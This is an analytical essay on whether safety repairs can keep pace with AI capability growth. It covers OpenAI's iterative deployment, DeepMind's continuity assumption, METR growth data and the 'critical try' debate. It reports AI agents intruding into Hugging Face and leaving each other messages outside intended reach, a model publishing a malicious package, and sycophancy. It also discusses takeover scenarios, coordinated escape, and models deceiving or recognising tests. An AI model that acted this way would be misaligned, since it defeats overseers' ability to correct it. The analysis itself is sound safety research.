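OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) explains why the company releases its models step by step. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a single leap from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous" world, developers can learn little from the systems they have, and can only practise for AGI's arrival by treating those systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI wrote that it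 did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT‑2.

OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, gains are gradual and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing systems to the public helps safety. OpenAI observed that people who expected abrupt gains saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual gains saw it as a chance to learn.

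This argument depends more on failures staying similar from one model to the next than on slow progress or smooth scaling. If the next model fails in new ways, experience with the current one won't help much, even if the gain in capability is small. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a critique by one author who does not speak for the whole institute. The response notes that forecasters normally call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend. But OpenAI also expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thinks the resulting world may differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s.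 The author doubts that existing trends alone would produce this. If OpenAI instead uses "continuous" to mean "slow and gradual", its forecast contradicts that even more plainly. Even if such a large change were predictable, that would not make it safe.

The reply is right that OpenAI never explains which claim it is making. Its position can still be read consistently as saying that each system is only a modest step beyond the last, but that developers take many steps in a few years. On that reading, the argument depends on whether developers can complete a repair between steps.

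MIRI also cites OpenAI's own 2023 statement that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that its methods at the time would therefore not scale to such systems. This is a reason to expect that evaluators would at some point start to miss failures they used to catch.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the company's account of GPT‑2. He said that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, as its current philosophy recommends (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). According to Brundage, none of that caution rested on the belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He feared that OpenAI was now setting up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could stop a release.

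Brundage took part in the decision, so he knows the reasons for it, although he also has a record to defend. The staged release fits his account at least as well as OpenAI's, because releasing a model in stages makes most sense if developers can learn something from each stage about the next. The fact that GPT‑2 turned out to be fairly harmless doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because a developer who expects continuous progress still has to choose how large each stage should be, and has good reason to start small when the failure might be hard to undo.

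### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. The report explicitly makes no assumption about how fast capabilities grow in calendar time, because AI systems may automate research and speed up their own development. Several years' worth of progress in a month would be compatible with approximate continuity if several years' worth of research had gone into it.

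Approximate continuity allows DeepMind to test its safety methods as it goes along, and to plan for the next few increases in scale instead of for arbitrarily powerful systems. The report accepts that some surprises will happen. It considers them tolerable under three conditions:

- They are not too large. A model doesn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one jump.
- They are not too frequent, so that developers can afford to deal with each one.
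- They are not too general. If only one skill improves suddenly, the model's other weaknesses will probably limit what it can do with that skill.

DeepMind cites a search through the history of technology, which found that very large jumps occurred but were rare. It also cites researchers who extrapolated average scores on broad language benchmarks to models trained with ten times the computing power and were off by at most 20 percentage points. Another group used a twentieth of the computing power to predict the average error across 17 tasks to within one point. Individual tasks are less predictable, but most reported jumps were below 50 points. The report found only a few jumps from chance-level accuracy to above 90%, and its two examples both involved about ten times more computing power for training.

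This is good evidence about averages, but an error of 20 points could separate a model that usually fails to break into a network from one that often succeeds. The historical evidence also provides little information about failures. Even if general capability rises exactly as predicted, some of the behaviour it makes possible may be new.

The report also mentions that a released model could suddenly become more capable if someone outside the company discovered a better way to prompt it or connect it to tools. This would complicate repair because users would have abilities that the developer never tested, and there would be no new release to trigger another round of tests.

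### Growth per repair cycle

Neither calendar time nor smooth scaling determines by itself whether repairs can keep up. What matters is how much capability grows during one repair. Let $D$ be the repair delay, from the first failure to the moment the revised specification is in effect, and let $T$ be the time in which capability doubles. Capability then grows during the repair by a factor of

$$g = 2^{D/T}$$

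The table uses METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, as the measure of capability.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 2-month repair | Growth during an 8-month repair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 4 |
| 7 months | 1.2 | 2.2 |

If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, a developer who needs eight months to repair a model will apply the repair to systems that handle tasks four times as long. This example assumes steady exponential growth and a developer who keeps introducing more capable systems during the repair. A developer who holds back the next model until the repair is ready keeps $g$ at 1 for its own systems.

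The cases involving OpenAI differ greatly on this measure. The company replaced the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o about five days after releasing it, which corresponds to 3% growth at a 4-month doubling time. For the Hugging Face intrusion, 106 days passed between the agent's first message in May and 26 August, when repairs were still under way. At the same doubling time, that corresponds to growth of at least 80%.

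By the same formula, with a 4-month doubling time, models released a month apart differ by a factor of 1.2, and models released a year apart differ by a factor of 8. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes, and he doubted that OpenAI's next systems would differ so little.

DeepMind proposes to handle faster progress by letting AI systems speed up safety work too. If the repair delay and the doubling time both shrink to a quarter, $g$ stays the same. But AI can't speed up every part of a repair. Suppose a 2-month repair takes one month of waiting for the harm to appear and one month of diagnosis and correction. If AI makes all research four times faster, the doubling time falls from four months to one, but the repair still takes 1.25 months because the wait is no shorter. Growth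 per repair rises from 1.4 to 2.4.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models part of this disagreement mathematically. In the model, the hazard depends on how capable systems are, how fast they are advancing and how much safety knowledge researchers have built up. If safety research receives a fixed share of resources and its productivity is constant, that knowledge grows at a constant rate per month, however fast capability is growing. In the paper's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Quadrupling the share of resources for safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, so extra spending is a weak substitute for more research time.

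In the model, stronger AI systems can also change how much a month of safety research achieves. DeepMind's plan depends on this effect being large. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers give some reason for optimism, but they worked on failures that people had already found.

Repairs can also fall behind even when capability grows gradually. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* shows that the gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if both grow smoothly. Yudkowsky likewise argues that people can lose control of a gradual process. But a widening gap may never become large enough to be dangerous.

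### What task length leaves out

A system that can complete tasks four times as long is not necessarily four times as dangerous. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, and a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other ways they differ from real work, most of which METR has acknowledged. The tasks don't involve other agents and rarely require a model to use a limited resource sparingly. Very few penalise mistakes, whereas irreversible harm mostly happens in settings that do.

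The usual standard of 50% success is also low. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that it gives no indication of reliability, which most employers need. Dangerous behaviour requires reliability only in some cases. DeepMind thinks the harms it worries about most require complex plans and therefore reliable performance. But an attacker who can keep trying without being caught needs much less reliability, because an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will break into about ten networks in a thousand.

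The human completion times behind the measure are also uncertain. They come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist might finish some tasks up to ten times faster. Using specialists' times would shorten the measured task lengths but would not necessarily change the doubling time.

### One year on several measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, which rose steadily in 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the increase at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

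METR's time horizon grew exponentially. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of roughly a working week for recent models such as GPT‑6 Astra. The longer doubling time doesn't prove that growth slowed after January, because METR had since added longer tasks.

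The best score on ARC‑AGI‑3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, rose abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March 2026, 30.2% in July and 62.7% on 3 September.

Part of the difference lies in the scales, because the same progress is a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential curve when measured in hours of task length. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the task length that a model completes 80% of the time. An increase of 14 points a year is then 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. At 16.4 points a year, it is one every 3.7 months.

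Tasks with many steps can turn a gradual improvement into an abrupt one. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole puzzle |
|---|---|
| 77% | 0.5% |
| 82% | 1.9% |
| 87% | 6.2% |
| 92% | 19% |
| 97% | 54% |

Each row adds five points per step, but most of the gain on the whole puzzle comes at the end. ARC‑AGI‑3 may not work exactly like this. The DeepMind report describes research by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that most apparent jumps on one large benchmark involved all-or-nothing scores or multiple-choice questions, and that smoother scores gave smoother curves. But the report cautions that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and may only think of a smoother score after the jump.

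An index also averages skills that improve at different times. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 166 points overall, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. At 14 points a year, the gap between mathematics and software is about five months of progress. New benchmarks tend to exaggerate jumps partly because designers often choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero.

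The software around a model also affects its performance. GPT‑6 Astra scored 62.7%, but on the same day the same model scored 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own methods for managing its working memory. DeepMind warns that this kind of sudden gain could follow a model's release.

For repairing a specification, the relevant measure of capability is the one that most resembles the failure. Mythos 5, for example, had to complete several steps in a row before it could publish its malicious package. When success depends on a sequence like this, a small improvement at each step can make a new kind of failure possible quite suddenly, and a steadily rising capability index would give little warning.

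Results on ordinary work are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code to run models for users. Naam calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest index scores, met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

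These results are a good reason not to treat a one-week time horizon as a week of dependable work. They are weaker evidence that repairs will keep up with gains in capability, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still unreliable at much of this work when they did it.

### A single jump or a lasting acceleration

The measurements can also be too noisy to show whether the pace of progress has changed. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not set a firm upper limit on its ability. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the test suite nearly saturated.

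In November, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for this from the public version. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites two economists who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace.

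The data fit more than one pattern of growth. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

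After a single jump, developers face one unusually difficult repair cycle before growth per cycle returns to normal, whereas an acceleration makes every later cycle harder. dprkay uses a trend of 29 points a year for Anthropic's recent models. If five points again correspond to one doubling, task length doubles about every two months and grows nearly 15-fold during an 8-month repair. At the earlier rate, about half as fast, it would grow fourfold.

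## The argument that one failure may allow no second attempt

A late repair is still useful if people can apply it to the next system, but some researchers expect a failure after which nobody could apply a repair at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that people will face at least one "critical try" with AI, meaning an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. He made the case in 2022 in a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and defended it in 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people).

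### The argument in steps

1. At some point, an AI system or a group of systems will be able to defeat any attempt to correct it.
2. Nobody can rehearse the first such case without facing the danger itself.
3. What people learn from earlier, safer systems will not transfer to that case well enough.
4. Therefore people cannot rely on repair by trial and error in that case.

Yudkowsky's 2022 list gives examples for the first premise, including a system that could reach the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble a dangerous device, and one that could build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked. He adds that a careful developer can't escape the problem by building only weak systems, because others will be able to build dangerous ones a couple of years later.

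To support the second premise, Yudkowsky compares testing an AI to lending people ten dollars to decide whom to trust with a billion. Suppose there are 100 applicants. Eighty are honest, ten are impulsive thieves who keep any loan half the time, and ten are patient thieves who will steal only a large sum. After ten small loans to each applicant, every impulsive thief has almost certainly kept at least one. Ninety applicants remain, and ten of them, or 11%, are patient thieves. The test has cut the risk of choosing a thief from 20% to 11%, but a thousand more small loans would not reduce it further. Karnofsky's King Lear problem is the same difficulty, since developers can't safely test what a system would do with real power.

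The argument leaves open whether the first critical try will fail. To predict disaster, Yudkowsky also needs the claim that a system built with present methods would probably turn against people, which he supports with other arguments. He doesn't demand perfection, and wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful and useful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought people could solve the problem in a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

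### What the historical cases show

Yudkowsky supports the third premise mainly with engineering and military history. His first two cases are the Mars lander Viking 1 and Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the feed lines over eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted.

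Before launching Mars Observer, NASA had learned from earlier probes, tested the equipment on Earth and understood the physics almost perfectly. But none of its tests reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. People can therefore learn a great deal from safe tests and still not know enough to prevent a failure.

Yudkowsky chose a mission that failed, so his example does not show how often such failures happen. He says that probes built with NASA's methods succeed more often than not. In the comments on the essay, a former aerospace engineer says that about half of the cubesats (very small, cheap satellites) launched up to 2009 never made contact or stopped transmitting within days. The failure rate later dropped to about 20%, which the commenter attributes mostly to companies that launched many copies of one design and to builders who bought parts that had already flown. Builders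 of a new satellite can thus benefit from other people's failures if they reuse what those people fixed.

AI developers also reuse a lot from one model to the next, but they change many things at once. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took part in the same discussion, says companies try out several improvements separately, combine them, test the combination at a small scale and then scale it up. He notes that relatively minor changes to a rocket's design have caused major failures.

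The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along most of its borders in 1929. France left a gap at the forested Ardennes because its commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans, protected by aircraft, came through faster than expected, and France fell.

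The French had learned from experience, and their forts would have worked very well in the First World War. But they were confident in some lessons that were wrong for the next war. The invasion was gradual, with one battalion crossing after another, but it was too fast for France to rebuild its defences. Although French soldiers fought many battles, these did not give France many attempts at the war.

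However, another commenter observes that Germany also had only one attempt, and its plan worked. So having a single attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely. France also regained its independence later in the war because other countries were still fighting, but if AI systems disempowered everyone, nobody would be left to help.

One commenter describes all three cases as a race between how quickly a situation goes wrong and how quickly people can correct it. Viking 1's engineers lost the ability to correct anything. On Mars Observer, no sensor detected the build-up of vapour, so the failure was silent until the explosion. France misjudged both speeds. The cases illustrate well what stops a repair, but they don't provide an estimate of either speed for AI. They also leave out differences that could make AI harder or easier to repair. A model, unlike a valve, might recognise a test and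 behave well until it is over. But developers can also run a model a thousand times under slightly different conditions, which NASA couldn't do with Mars Observer.

### Whether a system could defeat any correction

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, examines what the first premise would require. He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. He distinguishes four types:

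| Type of advantage | What would defeat people | How they might prevent it | Time to notice and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system | Too little once the attempt begins |
| Coordinated | Several systems agree to take over together | Depend less on AI to guard against AI, and keep systems from coordinating | Too little once the attempt begins |
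| Short-term correlated | Many systems seek power separately within a short period | Harder, since it happens even if the systems can't coordinate | Little |
| Long-term correlated | Many systems seek power separately over a long period | Contain each system before too many others follow | The most |

Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly avoid giving any single system such an advantage, and should try to. The coordinated type is harder to prevent because the likely defence against the unilateral type is other powerful AI systems. People may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, for example. The more they rely on such defenders, the more power they give to AI systems that could, in principle, act together. Those systems would also need a way to coordinate, which developers can try to deny them, though that may be hard in practice. The agents in the Hugging Face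 intrusion left messages for one another in a place that OpenAI had not meant them to reach.

In the correlated types, systems don't need to communicate. A war or a natural disaster could improve many systems' chances of success at the same time, and so could a visible attempt by one of them. The time between attempts therefore matters a great deal. Suppose people need three months to contain an escaped system and can deal with four at once. If twelve systems escape at even intervals over three years, people contain each one at about the time the next escapes. If all twelve escape in the same month, eight are free to gain power while people deal with the other four.

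Carlsmith also notes that the advantage may not arrive at a definite moment. One system might have a 1% chance of succeeding if it tried to take over, its successor 10%, and a later one 60%. People might not know when they were facing a critical try, and there could be several. Kokotajlo expects several, because each generation of AI systems will help to build the next. If one critical try fails with probability 1/3, at least one of two independent tries fails with probability

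$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$$

Small chances of surviving each round multiply, as in the theorems on irreparable errors. If both tries would fail for the same reason, the combined risk is closer to one third.

Paul Christiano accepts much of the first premise in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. But he considers it very unlikely that a single, extraordinarily powerful system would appear in a world otherwise much like today's. He expects other systems to have either killed people by more ordinary means or greatly advanced human research before any system could easily overpower people. If he is right, the first critical try may involve a weaker system than Yudkowsky imagines,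 and people may have better tools for dealing with it.

Yudkowsky argues that people who rely on AI systems to keep each other in check still can't try again if the whole scheme fails. This is true, but the scheme could still make failure much less likely. He argues separately that it wouldn't, because superintelligent systems could reach a bargain among themselves that left people out.

A reply to Carlsmith's essay points out that people could also lose control without any AI system gaining a decisive advantage. They might start a process they could stop but never do, perhaps because too much has come to depend on it. The first premise is therefore a forecast about both technology and people's choices, and it could turn out false if people choose well.

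### Whether people can practise for the first case

Carlsmith observes that any action is a critical try with respect to some assumption. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and if she is wrong, she can't learn from her mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. Similarly, a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano would be a disaster if it somehow caused an eruption, but that is also very unlikely. The term "critical try" describes how bad a failure would be, but people also need to know how likely the failure is.

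People sometimes succeed at something difficult on the first attempt, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. He says they generally do it by first working in less dangerous situations that resemble the real one closely enough to give them confidence. So the second premise rules out a full rehearsal, but success is still possible if a partial one is good enough.

Kokotajlo separates two properties that the phrase "first critical try" combines. A try is a "first" to the extent that it differs from everything before it, and how critical it is depends on whether people could accept its failure. Suppose a space capsule has carried ten crews safely, and an identical one is about to carry an eleventh. The flight is critical for the astronauts, but it's hardly a first, because only the crew is different. The first rocket to reach orbit is a first in many ways, even if nobody is in it.

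A critical try also differs from a deadline. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asks whether deflecting an asteroid allows only one attempt. Suppose the asteroid will hit in ten years and each mission takes three years to build, fly and assess. People then have three attempts, and can learn from the first two. If each mission takes six years, they have one attempt. But if their plan is a shield close to the Earth, they have one attempt however fast they work, because they can't see whether the shield holds until the asteroid arrives. Similarly, the French couldn't see whether the Maginot Line would hold until the Germans attacked.

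Developers can therefore try to make a future attempt more like earlier ones, or make its failure less serious. For the first aim, Kokotajlo suggests large tests that closely resemble the eventual deployment, combined with ways to keep the system from recognising them as tests. For the second, he suggests overlapping safeguards, monitoring, and rewards for AI systems that cooperate. He places much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it could reveal a dangerous failure while people can still stop it. Another commenter replied that a company that caught a problem this way would carry on for fear of being overtaken. This is a fair point about how companies would respond to a warning, but it doesn't show that a warning is impossible.

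Yudkowsky doesn't think that safeguards against an irreversible failure change the nature of the problem. The failure would still be irreversible if they stopped working, just as an aeroplane still has weight and would fall if its wings stopped working. This is a good reason to keep asking what would happen if a safeguard failed, but it gives little reason to expect one to fail, since aeroplanes rarely fall.

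Approaching the danger in small steps does not always provide practice either. One commenter imagines scientists who fear that a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They test a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and nothing happens. If ignition occurs only above some threshold, these tests do not show where it is. The scientists would need a theory that predicts the threshold, or a measurement from the smaller explosions that shows how close they are to it.

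The second premise is close to true by definition. If people can reliably switch a system off during a test, they are not testing a system that can stop them from doing so. They can still rehearse parts of the situation, for instance by giving a contained system a fake opportunity to escape. How much they learn depends on whether the system mistakes the opportunity for a real one, and capable models already reason about whether they are in a test.

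### Whether lessons from safer systems transfer

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. In his 2022 reply, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of moving back and forth between two claims: that people must get alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about it from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error from weaker systems.

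When the dispute resumed in 2026, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay answered that the issue had always been whether people would learn enough. Similarly, selling paintings can bring in money without covering a household's rent. If the rent is $1,000 and the paintings sell for $300, the household is still $700 short.

The essay supports this reading, because it says that earlier probes, tests and physics helped Mars Observer get as far as it did. The 2022 list also allows for gathering "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but it gives a very pessimistic view of how useful that information would be. Another commenter who checked the old texts judged Christiano's version to be only a mild exaggeration. Both sides now accept that people can learn something in advance, but they still disagree about how much.

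Christiano's main reason for optimism is that developers can keep training and checking systems as capability gradually increases, instead of relying on their methods to survive one large jump. This resembles OpenAI's argument from continuity, and it depends on developers being able to repair early failures. Suppose capability rises in ten steps, and at each step there is a 5% chance that the current safety methods stop working. A single leap across all ten steps, with no repairs, succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If developers can go one step at a time and repair any failure in the first seven, only the last three steps have to succeed without repairs, and the probability of success is $0.95^3$, or about 86%.

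Yudkowsky would object that the steps differ, because at one of them a system first becomes able to win, and it will know this if it reasons correctly. If the methods have a 50% chance of failing at that step and a 5% chance at each of the two steps after it, the probability of success falls to $0.5 \times 0.95^2$, or about 45%. The disagreement is thus largely about the chance of failure at the step where systems become dangerous, which gradual progress up to that point doesn't determine.

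Yudkowsky also argues in the 2022 list that many problems will first appear in systems that are already dangerous. One such problem is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He guesses that this problem is about average in how early it appears, so around half of the problems would come later, when a system may already be hiding them. Researchers could try to produce these problems early in the laboratory, but he thinks they would have to foresee all of them, create them in the right form and find solutions that still worked later.

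Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, people have already lost and the later problems make no difference. If they succeed, they can see the later problems and work on them. His reply is convincing if researchers solve deception completely. If they only reduce it, for example by catching four cases in five, some later problems could stay hidden. Some might also arise only in systems whose first serious failure would be final. Sam Marks's claim that early attempts at deception will be clumsy supports Christiano, since researchers could then study real cases.

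### A disagreement about quantities

Several people in the 2026 discussion concluded that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't settle how much transfers. One commenter calls the disagreement quantitative and says the essay offers no argument that could establish the relevant numbers for AI. Marks agrees. He says the essay didn't change his mind because he had never doubted that there will be critical tries, but he thinks work on weaker systems can substantially change the chance of catastrophe. In his view, the value of that work depends on how much time people have with these systems, how well they use it, and how similar the systems are to their successors.

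Yudkowsky argues that moving from safe AI to superintelligence will change conditions far more than moving Mars Observer from a test chamber into space, and that researchers understand the inside of an AI model much less well than NASA understood space. The second point is hard to dispute. But people can agree on how different the new conditions will be and still disagree about how similar they need to be for a method to work. A commenter suggests that the real disagreement may be about how the chance of success depends on similarity, which nobody in the discussion measures.

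A good theory can make up for a lack of similar cases. Yudkowsky writes that a space mission starts from an idea that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and that the hard part is making it work in practice. He contrasts this with a contagious virus meant to stop people ageing, which he says a sensible engineer would refuse to build because nobody knows what a working version would look like. He puts safe superintelligence in the same category as the virus. Another commenter, who is more hopeful about theory, compares AI safety with cryptography. Mathematicians can prove that a protocol is secure under stated assumptions, and engineers then check whether those assumptions hold. On this view, experiments on weak systems are useful mainly when a theory explains which of their results should carry over.

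AI systems might also supply some of the missing knowledge. Christiano expects them to speed up safety research greatly before they become catastrophically dangerous. This changes which attempt is critical. One reply notes that the first critical try could be the decision to hand safety research over to AI, the moment when AI systems could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence they eventually build. An AI system that helped with safety would only need to be trustworthy at its own level of capability, but people would rely on its judgement about more capable systems.

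Marks's factors also depend on how companies behave. Kokotajlo guesses that with one critical try and ordinary over-optimism, people would have about a one-third chance of failure, but he puts it at 80 or 90% if companies continue with their current plans to race each other. He thinks a company might pause for a month to run extra tests, but not for a year. In several of his organisation's war games, AI systems told company heads that they couldn't reliably align the next generation, and the company heads went ahead anyway. These numbers are personal judgements, and the war games are better evidence of what the players expect than of what would happen. Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.

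### Iterating towards a correctable system

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms asks whether developers could start with a system that is roughly corrigible, meaning that it mostly accepts correction, and improve it until it is fully corrigible. His example is Yunna, an AI from his novel *Red Heart*, which can run as thousands of cooperating copies of about human ability. People control how many copies run and how fast. They can read its reasoning, inspect its internal workings and set traps for it. Its training includes many examples of accepting shutdown and of reporting other copies that suggest a plot. Several people check each example, but some mistakes remain.

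He takes five reasons for failure from Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* and works out how each might affect Yunna:

| Reason for failure | How it might happen | Harms's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden gain in capability | An idea spreads between the copies and makes all of them much abler | Watchful people might notice and shut the system down, though a large enough jump would defeat them |
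| Deception | The system learns to play down an odd pattern of thought that no training example covers | A roughly corrigible system would search its own reasoning for such patterns, and so would people |
| Hidden problems | It likes to explain how corrigible it is, which gradually influences the people around it | The same double search |
| Not knowing what to look for | Nobody has an exact definition of corrigibility, so corrections may aim at the wrong thing | The idea may be simple enough for researchers to work out, partly by studying the system |
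| Getting only what people measure | Training it to help define corrigibility also trains it to persuade | Programs reword its arguments, and a panel of sceptical experts judges them |

Harms then combines these into three dangers, which he treats as independent. He gives sudden gains a 25% chance of ruining the plan, deception 50% and confusion about the goal 70%. The chance of avoiding all three is

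$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 11\%$$

He presents this as thinking aloud, and he considers the plan reckless. He claims only that nobody can know in advance that it would fail, whereas Wentworth is sure that it would. An 11% chance is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning that people shouldn't rely on trial and error here, but much less so with near-certainty that the method is useless. The independence is also doubtful, because a sudden gain in capability would make deception harder to catch.

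In the comments, Wentworth disputes the second and third answers. Training rewards what a system says and does, so it can reward text that sounds like an honest search for hidden schemes, but it can't directly reward the search itself. Faking the search may be easier than doing it. People and current models both invent explanations afterwards for how they reached an answer.

Harms responds with the example of a student who passes algebra tests. She might be cheating or have memorised a few tricks. But if she also solves harder problems, works alone in a room and explains the principles in an essay, each success is evidence that she understands algebra. He grants that an AI system might know that people are watching it, and suggests tests in which it seems to be unobserved. He also argues that developers mainly need good behaviour while they are still making repairs, and that they can train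 for this situation.

Wentworth replies that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are connected. He thinks they would often do better to ignore the easy measurement, since it is as likely to move their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one. He has a point in the case of the loans to would-be thieves, where repaying ten dollars is good evidence that a borrower isn't an impulsive thief but no evidence that he isn't a patient one. But an employer who understands this can still use the result correctly, so the example doesn't justify ignoring it. Harms adds that researchers can already look inside models to some extent, so they don't have to rely on behaviour alone.

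### What would count as evidence of transfer

The second premise is mainly conceptual, because it follows from what makes a case critical. The first and third premises are empirical, and so is the further claim that a first attempt would probably fail. Without that claim, the argument does not support a prediction of catastrophe.

Researchers can measure how well safety methods transfer between existing systems by taking the methods that work on one model, applying them unchanged to the next, and comparing the results. If the methods remove 90% of known failures from the old model, then removing 85% from the new one would mean that most of the lessons carried over, while removing 40% would mean that they did not. Researchers would also need to count the failures that appear only in the new model, because the methods were not designed for those.

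Results are mixed on whether findings from one model hold for another. Chen and colleagues' automated repairs still worked on models several times as large, which is evidence that repairs for known failures transfer. But GPT‑6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test for staying within authorised targets did not carry over to GPT‑6.1 Astra's behaviour. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, arguing from forecasting research, says it would be important evidence if safety staff at the leading companies reported learning a great deal from one model to the next, and thinks that anyone who predicts a sudden break in the pattern should have to argue for it.

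A harder test would involve faults that evaluators don't already know about. One team could train a model with a hidden bad motive, and another could try to find it with methods that worked on earlier models. Repeating this with increasingly capable models would show whether detection declines gradually or collapses. The exercise would also address Wentworth's worry, because the first team knows the right answer and can check whether the easy measurements point towards it. The results would be most informative around the point where models become good at recognising tests, since that is one of the changes Yudkowsky expects to matter.

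Predictions would help too. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky has made few concrete predictions about how AI would develop, and believes that Yudkowsky's would have been less accurate than those of people with views like Christiano's. Optimists could take the same test by stating which failures they expect in the next model and which repairs they expect to still work on it.

Even an excellent record would leave considerable doubt. Suppose safety methods transfer successfully across twenty generations of models. If the chance of failure were 14% at each step, twenty successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so a true chance slightly below 14% remains plausible. This calculation also assumes that the twenty-first step is like the previous twenty, which Yudkowsky denies.
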